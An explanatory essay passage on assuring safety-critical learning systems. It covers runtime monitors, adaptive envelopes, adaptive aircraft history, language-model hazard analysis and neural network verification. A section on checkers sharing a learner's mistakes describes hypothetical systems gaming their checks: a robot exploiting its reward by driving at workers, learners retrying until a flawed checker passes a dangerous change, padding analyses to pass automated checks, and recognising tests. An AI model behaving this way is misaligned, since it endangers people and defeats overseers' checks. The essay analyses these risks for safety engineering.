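Small errors in the model can matter. If a slope reduces the train's braking rate from 1 to 0.95 m/s², the train needs 210.5 m to stop from 20 m/s. If it starts braking at the last moment the original proof allows, it will pass e by more than 10 m. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which a disturbed system stays within a slightly larger set than the one in the original proof. Engineers who know the maximum size of the disturbance can therefore define a safe set that stops short of the real limit.

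*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the Simplex guarantee also requires the monitor and the backup to run correctly in every control cycle. An operating system fault that crashes either one can break the guarantee, even if the code of both is perfect.

Sensors pose a particular difficulty when a system uses machine learning to perceive the world. If the train's software misreads a signal and puts e in the wrong place, the monitor will enforce the wrong limit. *Synergistic Simplex* (May 2026) applies the Simplex idea to perception by having a learned component and a safety component cooperate. It favours using different algorithms or kinds of sensor over several copies of a learned component, because the copies may all make the same mistake.

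### Envelopes that widen with evidence

A fixed safety envelope has to allow for everything the engineers didn't know when they set it. For example, if they were unsure how strong a train's brakes were, they would assume weak ones, and the train would always have to run slowly. They can do better if the system starts with a cautious envelope and enlarges it as evidence comes in.

SafeOpt is an algorithm that uses test results to work out which untested controller settings are safe. Suppose engineers are tuning one setting of a drone's controller, and any value that scores below 50 is unsafe. They know that a value of 1.0 scores 80. If the score can change by at most 100 for each unit of the setting, every value from 0.7 to 1.3 must score at least 50. If they then test 1.3 and it scores 90, they know that every value up to 1.7 is also safe.

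SafeOpt replaces the fixed slope in this example with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate and an uncertainty for every untested setting. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) explains that the algorithm considers safe settings that might be the best so far or might enlarge the safe set, and tests the one with the most uncertain estimate. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) separates the safety limits from the performance score and lets the algorithm apply what it learned at one flying speed to another. Its experiments used a quadrotor, and it guarantees that the drone stays safe with high probability.

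The guarantee depends on the assumption about how sharply the score can change. If the score in the example could change by 200 per unit, the setting 1.3 might have scored only 20, and the drone could have crashed during the test. Engineers have to choose this assumption before they have much data. Feng and colleagues object that Gaussian process methods do not give rigorous guarantees under assumptions that are easy to check.

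In one method, an expert writes down a model with unknown quantities and proves that the system is safe for any correct bounds on them. In one version of the train example, the real acceleration is a = θu + φ, where u is the acceleration the controller commands, and θ and φ are unknown. If θ is at least θ₁ and φ is at most φ₂, a braking command of B slows the train at a rate of at least θ₁B − φ₂, provided this is positive. The shield uses this rate to calculate the stopping distance. With B = 1 m/s², θ₁ = 0.8 and φ₂ = 0.1 m/s², the rate is 0.7 m/s² and the stopping distance from 20 m/s is 286 m. If measurements later justify θ₁ = 0.95 and φ₂ = 0.02 m/s², the rate rises to 0.93 m/s² and the distance falls to 215 m. The engineers don't need a new proof, because the original one covers every correct pair of bounds.

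Measurements are noisy, so each new bound has a small chance of being wrong. The system starts with a safety budget, the total probability of failure that its designers will tolerate, and allocates part of it to each statistical bound. Averaging n independent measurements of the same quantity makes the allowance for noise shrink in proportion to 1/√n. Once the budget is used up, the system can no longer use statistics to tighten the bounds, but the existing bounds still apply and it can keep learning within them.

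If a learning system could choose its own evidence, it might keep only the most favourable measurements. Feng and colleagues prevent this by hiding measurement values from the part of the system that decides which measurements to combine and how much budget to use. They also prevent that part from using the same measurement in more than one control cycle.

The method was tested on simulated tasks. One train carried goods repeatedly over a hill, and another had to cope with tracks of unknown slope. A robot had to use a lamp to find a bridge over a river at night, and an aircraft had to avoid an intruder that might also be trying to avoid it. The return is the reward the agent earned after training, and the crash figures are averages for agents without a shield.

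| Task | Return, no shield | Return, fixed shield | Return, adaptive shield | Crashes in training, no shield | Crashes in testing, no shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on a hill | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 110.7 | 1.3 |
| Unknown slopes, irregular track | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 102.7 | 0.0 |
| Unknown slopes, regular track | 9.5 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 94.3 | 0.7 |
| Finding the bridge | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 | 325.7 | 0.7 |
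| Avoiding an aircraft | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 | 987.0 | 25.0 |

No agent with either kind of shield crashed in training or testing. The fixed shield lowered the agents' return, and on the river task it made success impossible because the robot could never find out where the bridge was. The adaptive shield recovered about half the lost return on the hill task and nearly all of it on the aircraft task. It increased computing time during training by at most 15%.

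The simulated worlds satisfied the assumptions in the proofs, so the absence of crashes is good evidence that the software works as intended, but it cannot show that a real train would satisfy them. There were also too few trials to confirm failure probabilities as small as those budgeted, which were 10⁻³ for the whole run on the hill and 10⁻⁷ per episode in the other tasks. The per-episode budgets add up over training. If every episode in the second task had lasted the full 100 steps, a train's 400,000 training steps would have made up 4,000 episodes, with a total permitted failure probability of 4 × 10⁻⁴.

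Another limitation is that new measurements can only make this kind of shield more permissive. This is reasonable if θ and φ are constant, as Feng and colleagues assume within each run. But if the train measures its brakes on dry rails and then it rains, the old bounds may be false, and the shield cannot withdraw them. The same would happen if the warehouse robot picked up a cart halfway through a run. Feng and colleagues allow for changes in slope along the track by assuming a maximum rate of change and loosening the bound as the train moves away from where it measured. Engineers can treat other changes similarly only if they have foreseen them and included them in the model.

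### What a monitor can enforce

Rushby cites a theoretical result that monitors can enforce only properties of the form "something bad does not happen". A monitor can stop a train before it passes e, because there is a definite point by which the monitor must act. It cannot enforce "the train eventually arrives", because however long the train has stood still, it might still move later. A shield could meet the stopping requirement by never letting the train leave the station.

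A deadline can turn a requirement that something good must eventually happen into a requirement that something bad must never happen. In the Airbus incident in which two engines ran out of fuel, the pumps failed to move fuel that they should eventually have moved. Rushby's solution is to require the pumps to run at least once an hour, so that a monitor can detect a violation after an hour without pumping. The engineers still have to choose a deadline early enough for someone to act on the warning, and they need a backup that can move the fuel.

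Requirements about rates, such as the stop-sign detector's 1% limit on false detections, need similar treatment because a single false detection does not violate the limit. Engineers could instead limit the number of false detections in any hundred kilometres, which a monitor can count, but they would have to justify this new requirement separately.

A safety monitor can also intervene when it shouldn't. In May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a violent upset when their instrument displays went blank. The display system had detected a roll rate of more than 40 degrees per second, treated it as implausible and reset itself, although the aircraft really was rolling that fast. The check was sensible for normal flight, but it removed the pilots' instruments when they most needed them. A learning system can make such mistakes more likely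 if it takes the machine into conditions that the monitor's designers considered impossible.

### How learning can weaken the same protection

Even a well-designed monitor sometimes fails, so the risk depends on how often the system needs it. Engineers call each occasion a demand. If a protection system fails once in every 1,000 demands and faces one demand a year, the expected number of hazardous events is 1 × 0.001 = 0.001 a year, or about one every thousand years. With fifty demands a year, it is 50 × 0.001 = 0.05, or about one every twenty years. Bringing the figure back to 0.001 would require a protection system that failed only once in 50,000 demands.

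Learning can cause this kind of increase without changing the limit or the protection system. The controller of a chemical plant may learn that yield improves near the maximum pressure, and so run the plant just below it. Small disturbances that used to be harmless now push the pressure over the trip point. Every part of the original proof may still be correct, but the plant is fifty times as dangerous as the safety case claims. (The multiplication assumes that each demand has its own independent chance of failure. A protection system that breaks and stays broken needs a different calculation.)

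In *Artificial Intelligence and Functional Safety*, Wiggins and Hume give the example of a pipeline system that could learn online to improve its performance within normal limits. They point out that such learning may change both how often demands are placed on the protection system and how quickly it must take over, so the original assumptions about them are valid only for a limited time.

Winther and Fredriksen regard an AI that triggers an independent safety function too often as mainly a reliability problem, because the plant shuts down unnecessarily. The calculation above shows that it can also be a safety problem. Their design includes a second monitor that returns control to the old controller before the plant reaches the point at which the safety function acts. If this monitor works well, the safety function should receive few extra demands. The engineers could also set a monthly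 limit on demands in the safety case, and stop the learning when the system exceeds it.

### Two adaptive aircraft

Aviation offers two tests of whether adaptation within a known function is manageable. One of the three X-15 rocket-powered research aircraft, the X-15-3, had an adaptive control system called the MH-96. Its gains determined how strongly the control surfaces responded to a given error. The system raised the gains until it detected signs of instability and then lowered them. This is much narrower than learning a new task, and pilots generally rated the X-15-3 at least as highly as the fixed-gain X-15s.

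On 15 November 1967 the X-15-3 went out of control at 230,000 feet and close to Mach 5, and its pilot, Major Michael Adams, was killed. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes it as the first and, at that date, only fatal flight accident involving a crewed aerospace vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. According to *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* (Barshi, Statler and Orr), the aircraft entered a spin and recovered, but then went into a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation. In the last part of that paper's timeline, the control surfaces were moving at 26 degrees per second before the aircraft broke up.

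The adaptive system was one of several causes. According to NASA's summary, the accident board concluded that Adams had let the aircraft drift off its heading because of distraction, a misread display and possibly vertigo. An electrical disturbance had made the controls less effective and added to his workload. The board found that the MH-96 then caused the aircraft to break up during re-entry. In *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014) likewise emphasise how failures of power, control and instruments combined with interface flaws to mislead the pilot.

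The accident is strong evidence that adaptation can be unsafe even when it only adjusts a few numbers in a familiar task. It is weaker evidence against the methods in this section, because the MH-96 was supposed to detect instability and correct it by adjusting its own gains, whereas in Simplex a separate component with its own proof does that job. Such a component would have helped only if its recoverable set had included a hypersonic aircraft coming out of a spin with a damaged electrical supply.

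NASA later flew a neural network that learned in flight on the NF-15B, a heavily modified F-15. The network was meant to help a damaged aircraft survive by adapting to changes in how it handled. In *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, Bosworth and Williams-Hayes (2007) report trials in which the control software simulated a jammed stabilator, a movable tail surface, and the network had to adapt while a pilot flew the aircraft, including in formation. In *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, Burken, Hanson and colleagues conclude that the earlier flights had shown potential for better performance, and describe further work to improve the network.

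NASA planned to test the F-15's experimental software first on a ground rig and then in a limited flight envelope, according to its fact sheet on the project. Bosworth's *F-15 IFCS* lists conventional control software as the aircraft's primary system, with a separate research mode for the experiment. This arrangement resembles Simplex, with the conventional software in the role of the trusted backup.

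The two histories partly support the claim that learning inside an envelope is manageable. The F-15 project shows that engineers could let a neural network learn in a piloted aircraft if they restricted the flight conditions and kept conventional controls. However, these were research flights with simulated failures, so they do not show that the network would meet the standards for an airliner. The X-15 shows what can happen when several faults push an adaptive system outside the conditions in which it works, which is also when adaptation would be most useful.

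### Hazards that the envelope leaves out

The train's monitor protects against only one hazard, passing e. Suppose the train learns to save time by running at full speed for as long as it can and then braking as hard as possible. It always stops before e, so the monitor does not intervene, but standing passengers may fall. The monitor's own emergency braking could injure them too. The engineers could limit how sharply the train brakes, but this would increase its stopping distance, so they would have to redo the original proof.

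*Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) describes the aim of an automatic emergency brake in similar terms. If S is the set of known safe states, the brake must always take the car from one state in S to another. The paper argues that in an open environment, such as a public road, engineers are uncertain about S as well as about the car's behaviour. A proof that the car stays in S does not reduce the uncertainty about S.

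Like the warehouse robot's speed limiter, the train's monitor protects only against the hazards engineers built it to prevent, even when the train learns a new function. If the train learns to carry freight, the monitor will not detect that the freight is flammable, because its model has no variable for cargo.

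## Why is it hard to automate the whole safety process?

When a train learns to carry flammable freight, someone has to notice that fire is now a hazard. If software could identify the hazard, set a suitable requirement, verify that the train meets it and accept the remaining risk, rechecks would always keep up, however fast the train learned. Nobody can yet automate all of this, which is the fifth premise of the argument that a fast learner cannot be assured. Software can already run thousands of tests overnight or recalculate a stopping distance in microseconds, but it is much worse at working out what to test and which distances matter.

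### Searching for hazards

One systematic way engineers look for hazards is a hazard and operability study (HAZOP). According to the UK Ministry of Defence, a team with substantial experience of the design takes a full description of a process and questions every part of it to find out how the process could depart from its designers' intentions. The chemical industry widely adopted the method after the Flixborough disaster, which killed 28 people.

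Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a newer method developed by Nancy Leveson, focuses on commands. Analysts draw the system as a set of controllers, which can be people or software, and list the commands each one gives. They ask whether it would be dangerous to omit a command, to give it, to give it too early or too late, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long. They call each dangerous case an unsafe control action.

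Software can easily generate these questions. If the warehouse robot's controller can accelerate, brake and turn, its three commands and the four types of error give 12 questions. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that creates a slot for every combination of controller, command and type of error. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, must fill each slot with an unsafe control action or explain why there isn't one.

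The tool cannot skip a slot, but it only has slots for the controllers and commands that the language model lists. If the model leaves out the worker who hitches the cart to the robot, who is also a controller, the tool will not prompt it to consider badly hitched carts. Even when the right slot exists, the model has to identify the circumstances that make a command dangerous. For example, turning is dangerous when the robot is towing a cart and someone is standing beside it, so the model has to account for both the cart and the bystander.

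In *The Competence Shadow*, Siddique (2026) argues that nobody can verify before a system goes into use that an analysis has found every failure that could cause harm. Some failures come to light only through incidents, often years after the design is final, and companies tend to keep incident records private because of legal liability and commercial secrecy. There is therefore no reliable way to tell when an automated hazard search is complete, and the search program has little feedback to learn from. Feedback on a missed hazard might take ten years to arrive, compared with hours for feedback on a Go program's moves.

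### Turning "acceptably safe" into a number

After engineers identify a hazard, they have to decide how much protection it needs, which can depend on circumstances outside the machine. Siddique gives the example of a humanoid robot moving its arm unexpectedly. The severity is low in a supervised factory cell, high in a rehabilitation clinic whose patients cannot move away easily, and critical in the home of someone with dementia who may not understand a warning signal.

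ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, makes this decision as mechanical as possible. Engineers rate each hazardous event for severity (up to 3), exposure, or how often the situation arises (up to 4), and controllability (up to 3), where a higher score means the harm is harder for people to avoid. For events that score at least 1 on every scale, using the standard's table is equivalent to adding the three scores. A total of 10 gives level D, the most demanding, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Lower totals require only ordinary quality management (QM).

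*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a hazard that human experts and a language model rated differently. A car is slowing down from 40 km/h at a junction when its motor unexpectedly produces drive force, and a pedestrian or cyclist is crossing 33 m ahead. Both rated the exposure 4 and the severity 3, but the experts rated the controllability 1 and the model rated it 3. The experts' ratings add up to 8, or level B, and the model's to 10, or level D. The addition is easy to automate, but it is hard to judge whether an ordinary driver, with about three seconds at that speed, would manage to stop.

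The safety process is even harder to automate for systems without an established standard. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that people often have to judge the severity of harm from AI before any has occurred, which makes it hard to set an acceptable threshold. A common substitute is to show that the new system is no worse than whatever it replaces, but often nobody certified the old arrangement either. Software can make the comparison, but a person has to decide that the old arrangement was good enough to serve as the standard.

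### Verifying against an incomplete description

Formal verification needs a precise specification and a model of the system's surroundings. For learned perception, engineers may be unable to write even the specification. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, note that safety requirements concern objects and the distances between them, whereas a camera supplies pixels. To prove that a detector never misses a pedestrian, engineers would need an exact definition of which arrays of pixels show one. That definition would itself be a pedestrian detector, so there would be no need to train one. Engineers therefore usually prove narrower properties, such as that a small change in brightness does not alter the detector's answer, and even those proofs take a lot of computation for large networks.

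Language models can draft specifications. Zheng and colleagues want engineers to check whether each draft is consistent, whether any system could satisfy it, whether it is connected to the original requirements and whether it agrees with the system's observed behaviour. Software can do most of these useful checks, but they can miss a rule that is no longer safe. For example, the rule "never exceed 3.6 m/s" would pass them all on the day the warehouse robot started towing. The rule is consistent, the robot stays within it, and it comes from a real requirement, but the limit is now too high because the robot's brakes have a heavier load to stop.

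For this reason, Zheng and colleagues want language models to assist engineers and want other tools or people to check the results independently. They add that this works only where someone can formally specify what counts as a correct result.

### Accepting the remaining risk

Suppose towing saves the warehouse's owner £50,000 a year, but gives each of the five people at the loading bay a 1 in 10,000 chance of serious injury each year. A different route would spread the same total risk among all fifty staff, at 1 in 100,000 each. Software can calculate these figures, but software set to minimise the expected number of injuries would rate both routes equally, while the workers at the loading bay would probably prefer the second. Whether either route is acceptable depends on who gains, who is in danger and whether they agreed to the risk, and more data about the robot would not settle these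 questions.

The person who accepts a risk also has to answer for it. An engineer or manager who approves a dangerous machine can be questioned in court, dismissed or barred from the profession, which gives them a reason to refuse. A program lacks that reason because it faces no comparable consequences.

People could make the judgement in advance, for example by authorising the software to accept any change that keeps each worker's risk below 1 in 100,000 a year, and taking responsibility for that rule. This seems reasonable for the hazards they considered when they wrote it. If the robot later learned a route that endangered lorry drivers waiting outside, a rule about workers would not cover them, and someone would have to make a new decision.

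### What Rice's theorem rules out

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no general procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it has a given non-trivial behavioural property. A property is behavioural if it depends on what a program does, not how it is written. It is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. "Never commands a speed above 3.6 m/s" is both behavioural and non-trivial, so Rice's theorem might seem to rule out checking it automatically.

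The proof builds on an earlier one by Alan Turing, who showed in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will finish or run forever. Suppose a checker could always determine whether a program ever commands more than 3.6 m/s. For any program P, we could write a new one that runs P with its outputs disconnected and then commands 4 m/s. The new program would break the speed limit if and only if P finishes, so the checker could determine whether any program finishes. Turing proved that this is impossible, so no such checker can exist.

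The theorem rules out a single procedure that gives a correct yes or no for *every* program. Engineers can still prove things about particular programs, as they did for the train's monitor. The theorem also assumes that programs have unlimited memory. A computer with n bits of memory has only 2ⁿ possible states, so software could in principle examine them all. This is impractical for large systems, because 300 bits already allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, but it works for small ones like the pipeline drone.

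Questions about some restricted classes of program are also decidable. Many neural networks do a fixed number of additions, multiplications by fixed weights and comparisons with zero for each input, so they always finish. For such a network, an algorithm can determine whether any input within given ranges produces an output above a given limit, although this may take too long to be practical.

A checker can also return "don't know". If engineers reject every change that gets this result, they will lose some safe changes but won't accept an unsafe one. Rice's proof doesn't rule out this approach, which suits learning systems rather well because designers can restrict the learner to the kinds of change their checker can handle.

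The theorem does not explain why the safety process should need people, because it applies to them too. Human engineers have no known method for deciding such properties for every program, yet they regularly certify software. Even a perfect program checker would not find the swinging cart unless somebody first thought to ask about it.

### Checkers that share the learner's mistakes

Suppose a learner picks up a dangerous behaviour in 1% of its updates, and a separate checker has a blind spot in 1% of updates. If these failures are independent, a dangerous update gets through once in 10,000. If half of the checker's blind spots coincide with the learner's mistakes, one gets through in every 200, which is fifty times as often. Testing each component alone would not reveal this overlap, because their individual failure rates are still 1%.

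An automated checker can share the faults of the learner it checks. If both trained on photographs taken in summer, both may fail to recognise a stop sign covered in snow. Two copies of the same language model are likely to overlook the same hazards. Sharing an objective can be worse than sharing training data or a model. The warehouse robot earned a high reward when it learned to drive straight at workers so that they would jump aside, and a checker that judged behaviour by the same reward would rate this as excellent.

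Wu and colleagues tested for one version of this problem, in which a language model favours models from its own family when grading them. They used a Qwen model to grade the output of nine models, two of which were also from the Qwen family. They had GPT-5.5 grade the output of those two as well, and compared both graders with human experts. The graders' correlations with the experts differed by at most 0.027, so being from the same family seems to have made little difference. But they could check this only because they had the experts' ratings, which a fully automated process would not have.

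Tetteh and colleagues applied their tool to its own design to see whether it would find the safety rules it needed, such as recording every call to the language model. A pair of strong models recovered all eight rules. A weaker pair, which presumably needed more supervision, recovered three, so it was worse at working out what supervision it needed.

Training the learner against the checker creates a further problem. Suppose the checker wrongly accepts 1% of dangerous changes, and the learner keeps generating new ones until one passes. If the checker's errors are independent, the chance that a dangerous change gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63% within 100 attempts and about 95% within 300. A learner that uses each rejection to improve its next attempt may need far fewer attempts.

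A learning system could exploit some of Tetteh and colleagues' automatic checks, which search an analysis for vague wording, missing statements of confidence and references to unverified standards. A system trained to pass them could learn to put a meaningless confidence level beside every hazard. Developers can keep the checker's results out of training, but if they keep adjusting the system until it passes, they are doing by hand what training would have done. A capable system may also recognise when it is being tested. Software that checks formal proofs is much harder to exploit. A correct proof checker rejects every invalid proof, however many the system tries, so the system can exploit only what the specification leaves out.

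### How well language models find hazards

Hazard analysis used to be the part of the process that software could hardly attempt. Language models can now attempt it, and several groups have compared the models' analyses with those of experts.

In *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used ChatGPT to apply STPA to a car's automatic emergency brake and to a system that adjusts electricity demand. Experts had already published analyses of both. When the researchers asked for the whole analysis at once, ChatGPT found some new unsafe control actions but missed some that the experts had found. When they led it through the method one step at a time, it found all of the experts' unsafe control actions and some new ones. It did best when experts studied each answer before asking the next question, but this also took the most time and skill.

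This is encouraging, but the comparison is a little unfair to the original analysts, who had published one analysis, while the experts working with ChatGPT could reconsider at every step. Another round might have helped the original analysts too. Qi and colleagues also found a trade-off between inventing hazards and missing them. A prompt based on the structure of STPA raised the proportion of correct answers by about 9 percentage points compared with a plain question, but it produced on average 1.5 fewer correct unsafe control actions per command than a general-purpose prompt did.

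In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave four models the same diagram of pipes and instruments and had them produce complete HAZOP worksheets without help. Every worksheet scored above 86% on a measure of similarity to one prepared by experts, but only 19% to 37% of the accident scenarios were valid. Gemini produced the most scenarios, about 34 per worksheet. Even if 37% of these were valid, an expert would have to discard more than 20. The models also relied heavily on procedures as safeguards, with little variety in other kinds of protection.

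In *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025) had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out STPA and a second method, which examines how ordinary variations in different tasks can combine to cause an accident. Working alone, both models failed to treat the system as a whole and did not build on their own earlier answers, which is a serious weakness in STPA because each step depends on the one before. Siddique cites a study by Charalampidou and colleagues in which experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 produced.

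These were mostly older models. Wu and colleagues used newer ones, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and far more cases. Certified safety engineers had analysed 3,000 situations in which a car's motor produces drive force that nobody requested, and the researchers tested nine models on 1,000 of them. They gave each model three worked examples, with and without an instruction to reason step by step, for a total of 18 combinations.

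The models nearly always identified who was in danger, but their descriptions of how the accident would happen matched the experts' poorly. The best score was 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models often left out details such as a bend, a slippery road or the distance to the car in front, which affect whether the driver can avoid a collision.

The models also rated the risk poorly. The table compares the best model with a few simple rules that the researchers wrote by hand, such as "if a pedestrian or cyclist is involved, the severity is 3". The score is macro-F1, which is 1 for perfect ratings and gives rare categories as much weight as common ones.

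| Rating | Simple rules | Best language model | Combinations beaten by the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 0.113 | 0.318 | 0 of 18 |
| Severity | 0.444 | 0.514 | 12 of 18 |
| Controllability | 0.145 | 0.216 | 13 of 18 |
| Overall safety level | 0.171 | 0.261 | 5 of 18 |

The most worrying mistake is to rate an event as QM, so that it gets no special protection, when the experts had put it at level A, B or C. The models did this in 14.9% of such cases with worked examples alone, and in 41.0% when they had to reason step by step. For level C, the highest in the collection, the rate rose from 10.8% to 39.2%. Yet step-by-step reasoning improved some models' overall accuracy, because so many of the events really are QM that a model can gain accuracy by choosing QM more often. A developer who looked only at accuracy could therefore choose the more dangerous method.

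The study covers only one type of malfunction, so models might do better or worse on others. It is still the strongest evidence here against letting a language model rate risks unaided, because it used many real cases and recent models.

### When experts review the output

Fraunhofer IKS's *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification* calls the single request in its title unsuitable for safety engineering, partly because the answers often lack a consistent structure. An expert can correct the model's list, but a reviewer who starts from that list may find fewer hazards than one who starts without it.

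Siddique gives several reasons. The machine's list of hazards influences what reviewers think of as a hazard, and checking it takes time they could have spent looking for others. Reviewers may doubt a hazard that they found but the machine did not. Managers who see the machine finish in minutes may also shorten the schedule.

Siddique puts illustrative numbers on these effects. Suppose an engineer alone finds 85% of hazards and the machine alone finds 65%. Reading the machine's list first multiplies the engineer's ability to find the rest by 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 ≈ 0.10, one factor for each effect. The engineer then finds only about 8.6% of what the machine missed, and together they find

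0.65 + 0.35 × 0.086 ≈ 0.68

The pair does worse than the engineer alone. If the engineer works first and then asks the machine for anything missing, Siddique's estimate rises to 90%. By the same formula, the machine would need to find about 84% of hazards by itself before reading its list first did no harm. (Siddique gives this threshold as 74%, which does not follow from the formula.)

No one has measured these factors in safety engineering, so the figures show how the effects could combine and do not predict what will happen in practice. Siddique cites some evidence for the general concern, a field experiment with 758 consultants in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. The practical lesson is that engineers should make their own list before they see the machine's. This is easy to do, but it means that the machine saves them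 less time, which matters if the aim is to keep up with a system that learns every night.

### The comparison with human analysts

To be worth using, an automated process only has to be at least as good as what people do now, and people miss hazards. Assessors of the prostate diagnosis system found new hazards after it was in clinical use, and the requirements for the Airbus fuel computers had a flaw that nobody noticed until engines were starved of fuel in flight. Siddique expects that five experienced engineers would draw five different fault trees (diagrams of how failures combine) for the same system.

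Experts in other fields also disagree. *Optimizing Large Language Models for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance* (2026) cites a 2007 study in which five senior drug safety specialists assessed 31 pairs of a drug and an adverse event. Their agreement was 0.05 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The paper argues that it is unrealistic to expect a language model to match one panel of experts perfectly. That seems right, but matching a panel is also weak evidence that a model is correct, because when experts disagree this much, a model can match some of them and still be wrong.

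Car safety engineers may be more consistent than models. In Wu and colleagues' collection, two reviewers agreed on about 90% of the entries, while the most accurate model gave the right overall safety level in 53% of cases. But the reviewers were reviewing existing analyses, so two teams starting from scratch would probably agree less often.

Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, they report that language models can complete STPA tasks with high accuracy on models of real systems built by engineers. Language models are also quick and cheap. The cheapest worksheet in the HAZOP study cost about one cent. Experts cannot hold a workshop every time a thousand robots learn something, so without a mediocre automatic recheck there may be no recheck at all. This is a good argument for adding automatic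 checks to systems that people already allow to learn. It is a weaker argument for allowing a new system to learn, because its owners could keep it frozen until people have time to look at it.

To show that a machine is as good as people, researchers would need to know how many hazards people miss. They could estimate this by asking two teams to analyse the same system separately. Suppose one team finds 40 hazards and the other finds 30, of which 24 are also on the first team's list. Since the first team found 24 of the second team's 30, or 80%, it probably found about 80% of all the hazards, which suggests a total of 40/0.8 = 50. The two teams found 46 different hazards between them, so about four remain. This estimate is too low if both teams tend to find the same obvious hazards. That would happen with a language model and an engineer who learned from the same textbooks, and their agreement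 would make the analysis look more complete than it was.

A better test would use hazards that were discovered only after a machine entered service. Researchers could choose a machine that has been in use for many years, give its original design documents to a group of experts and to the software, and count how many of the hazards behind its later accidents each one finds. The accidents would have to be missing from the language model's training data, and companies would have to release their records. Researchers should also count severe hazards separately, because finding many minor hazards does not make up for missing one that could kill someone.

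A test for a learning system should also involve a change. Qi, Wu and Lee and their colleagues all asked for an analysis of a system or situation as it stood. Software for automatic rechecks would instead receive an existing analysis and a description of what the system had just learned. It would have to distinguish towing, which adds a hazard at the robot's side, from reading a new shelf label, which probably adds none. Researchers could give experts and software the same set of harmless and dangerous changes, then count the dangerous ones each let through, the harmless ones each stopped, and the hours of expert time each needed.

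## When does a proof of safety survive a change to the model?

Software is better at verifying a precisely stated property than at finding hazards. A runtime monitor enforces its limit from outside the learned model, so its proof does not depend on the model. Engineers can also prove properties of the model itself, but any change the model undergoes through learning may invalidate those proofs.

Cheng and Yan (2020), in *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, write the usual claim about a neural network f as

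for every x in D_in, f(x) is in D_out

D_in is the set of inputs that the claim covers, and D_out is the set of outputs that the engineers accept. Unlike a test, which checks one input at a time, a proof covers every input in D_in, even if there are infinitely many. If learning replaces f with f′, the old proof no longer applies directly, but showing that the claim is still true may take very little work.

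### A budget for small changes

Suppose a very simple model sets the warehouse robot's speed as a fraction of its 3.6 m/s limit. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and its output is

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

The requirement is y ≤ 1. If y is negative, the robot stands still. With weights of (0.5, 0.3), the largest output is 0.8, which occurs when both inputs are 1. For any weights, the largest output is |w₁| + |w₂|.

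This leaves a margin of 0.2. Neither input is larger than 1, so changing a weight by some amount can raise the output by at most that amount. The property therefore still holds after any update whose absolute weight changes add up to 0.2 or less.

| New weights | Sum of changes | Largest output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.35) | 0.15 | 0.95 | Passes without a new proof |
| (0.3, 0.55) | 0.45 | 0.85 | Needs a new proof and passes it |
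| (0.7, 0.35) | 0.25 | 1.05 | Needs a new proof and fails |

The budget is cautious because it counts falls and rises in the weights alike. In the second update, the 0.2 fall in the first weight counted against the budget even though it made the output smaller. A budget is useful for a large network, where a new proof can take hours or days but adding up the weight changes is still quick. With only two weights it is unnecessary, because the new proof is a single addition.

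Engineers have to measure each update from the original model, here (0.5, 0.3), as with the robot's slowly weakening brakes. If they accepted (0.6, 0.35) and then allowed a further change of 0.2, the model could reach (0.7, 0.45), with a largest output of 1.15. Alternatively, they can prove the property for (0.6, 0.35) and measure later updates from there, with a smaller budget of 0.05.

### Interval propagation and branch-and-bound

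A real network has several layers of units. Each unit adds up weighted values from the layer before and applies a simple function to the total. The most common function in this research is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Here is a small network adapted from an example of Cheng and Yan's:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(−2x₁ + x₂)

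h₃ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

y = 2h₁ + 2h₂ − h₃

Suppose both inputs lie between −1 and 1 and the requirement is y ≤ 9.

Interval propagation carries a lowest and a highest possible value through the network, one layer at a time. The sum x₁ − 2x₂ lies between −3 and 3, so h₁ lies between 0 and 3. h₂ has the same range, and h₃ lies between 0 and 2. For the upper bound on y, the software takes the highest values of h₁ and h₂ and the lowest value of h₃, because h₃ has a negative weight. This gives 2 × 3 + 2 × 3 − 0 = 12.

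Since 12 is more than 9, the calculation does not settle the question. The real maximum is 6, which the network reaches at x₁ = −1 and x₂ = 1. The bound is too high because interval propagation treats the units as independent. h₁ and h₂ cannot both be 3 for the same input, because h₁ is 3 only when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, and h₂ is 3 only when x₁ = −1 and x₂ = 1.

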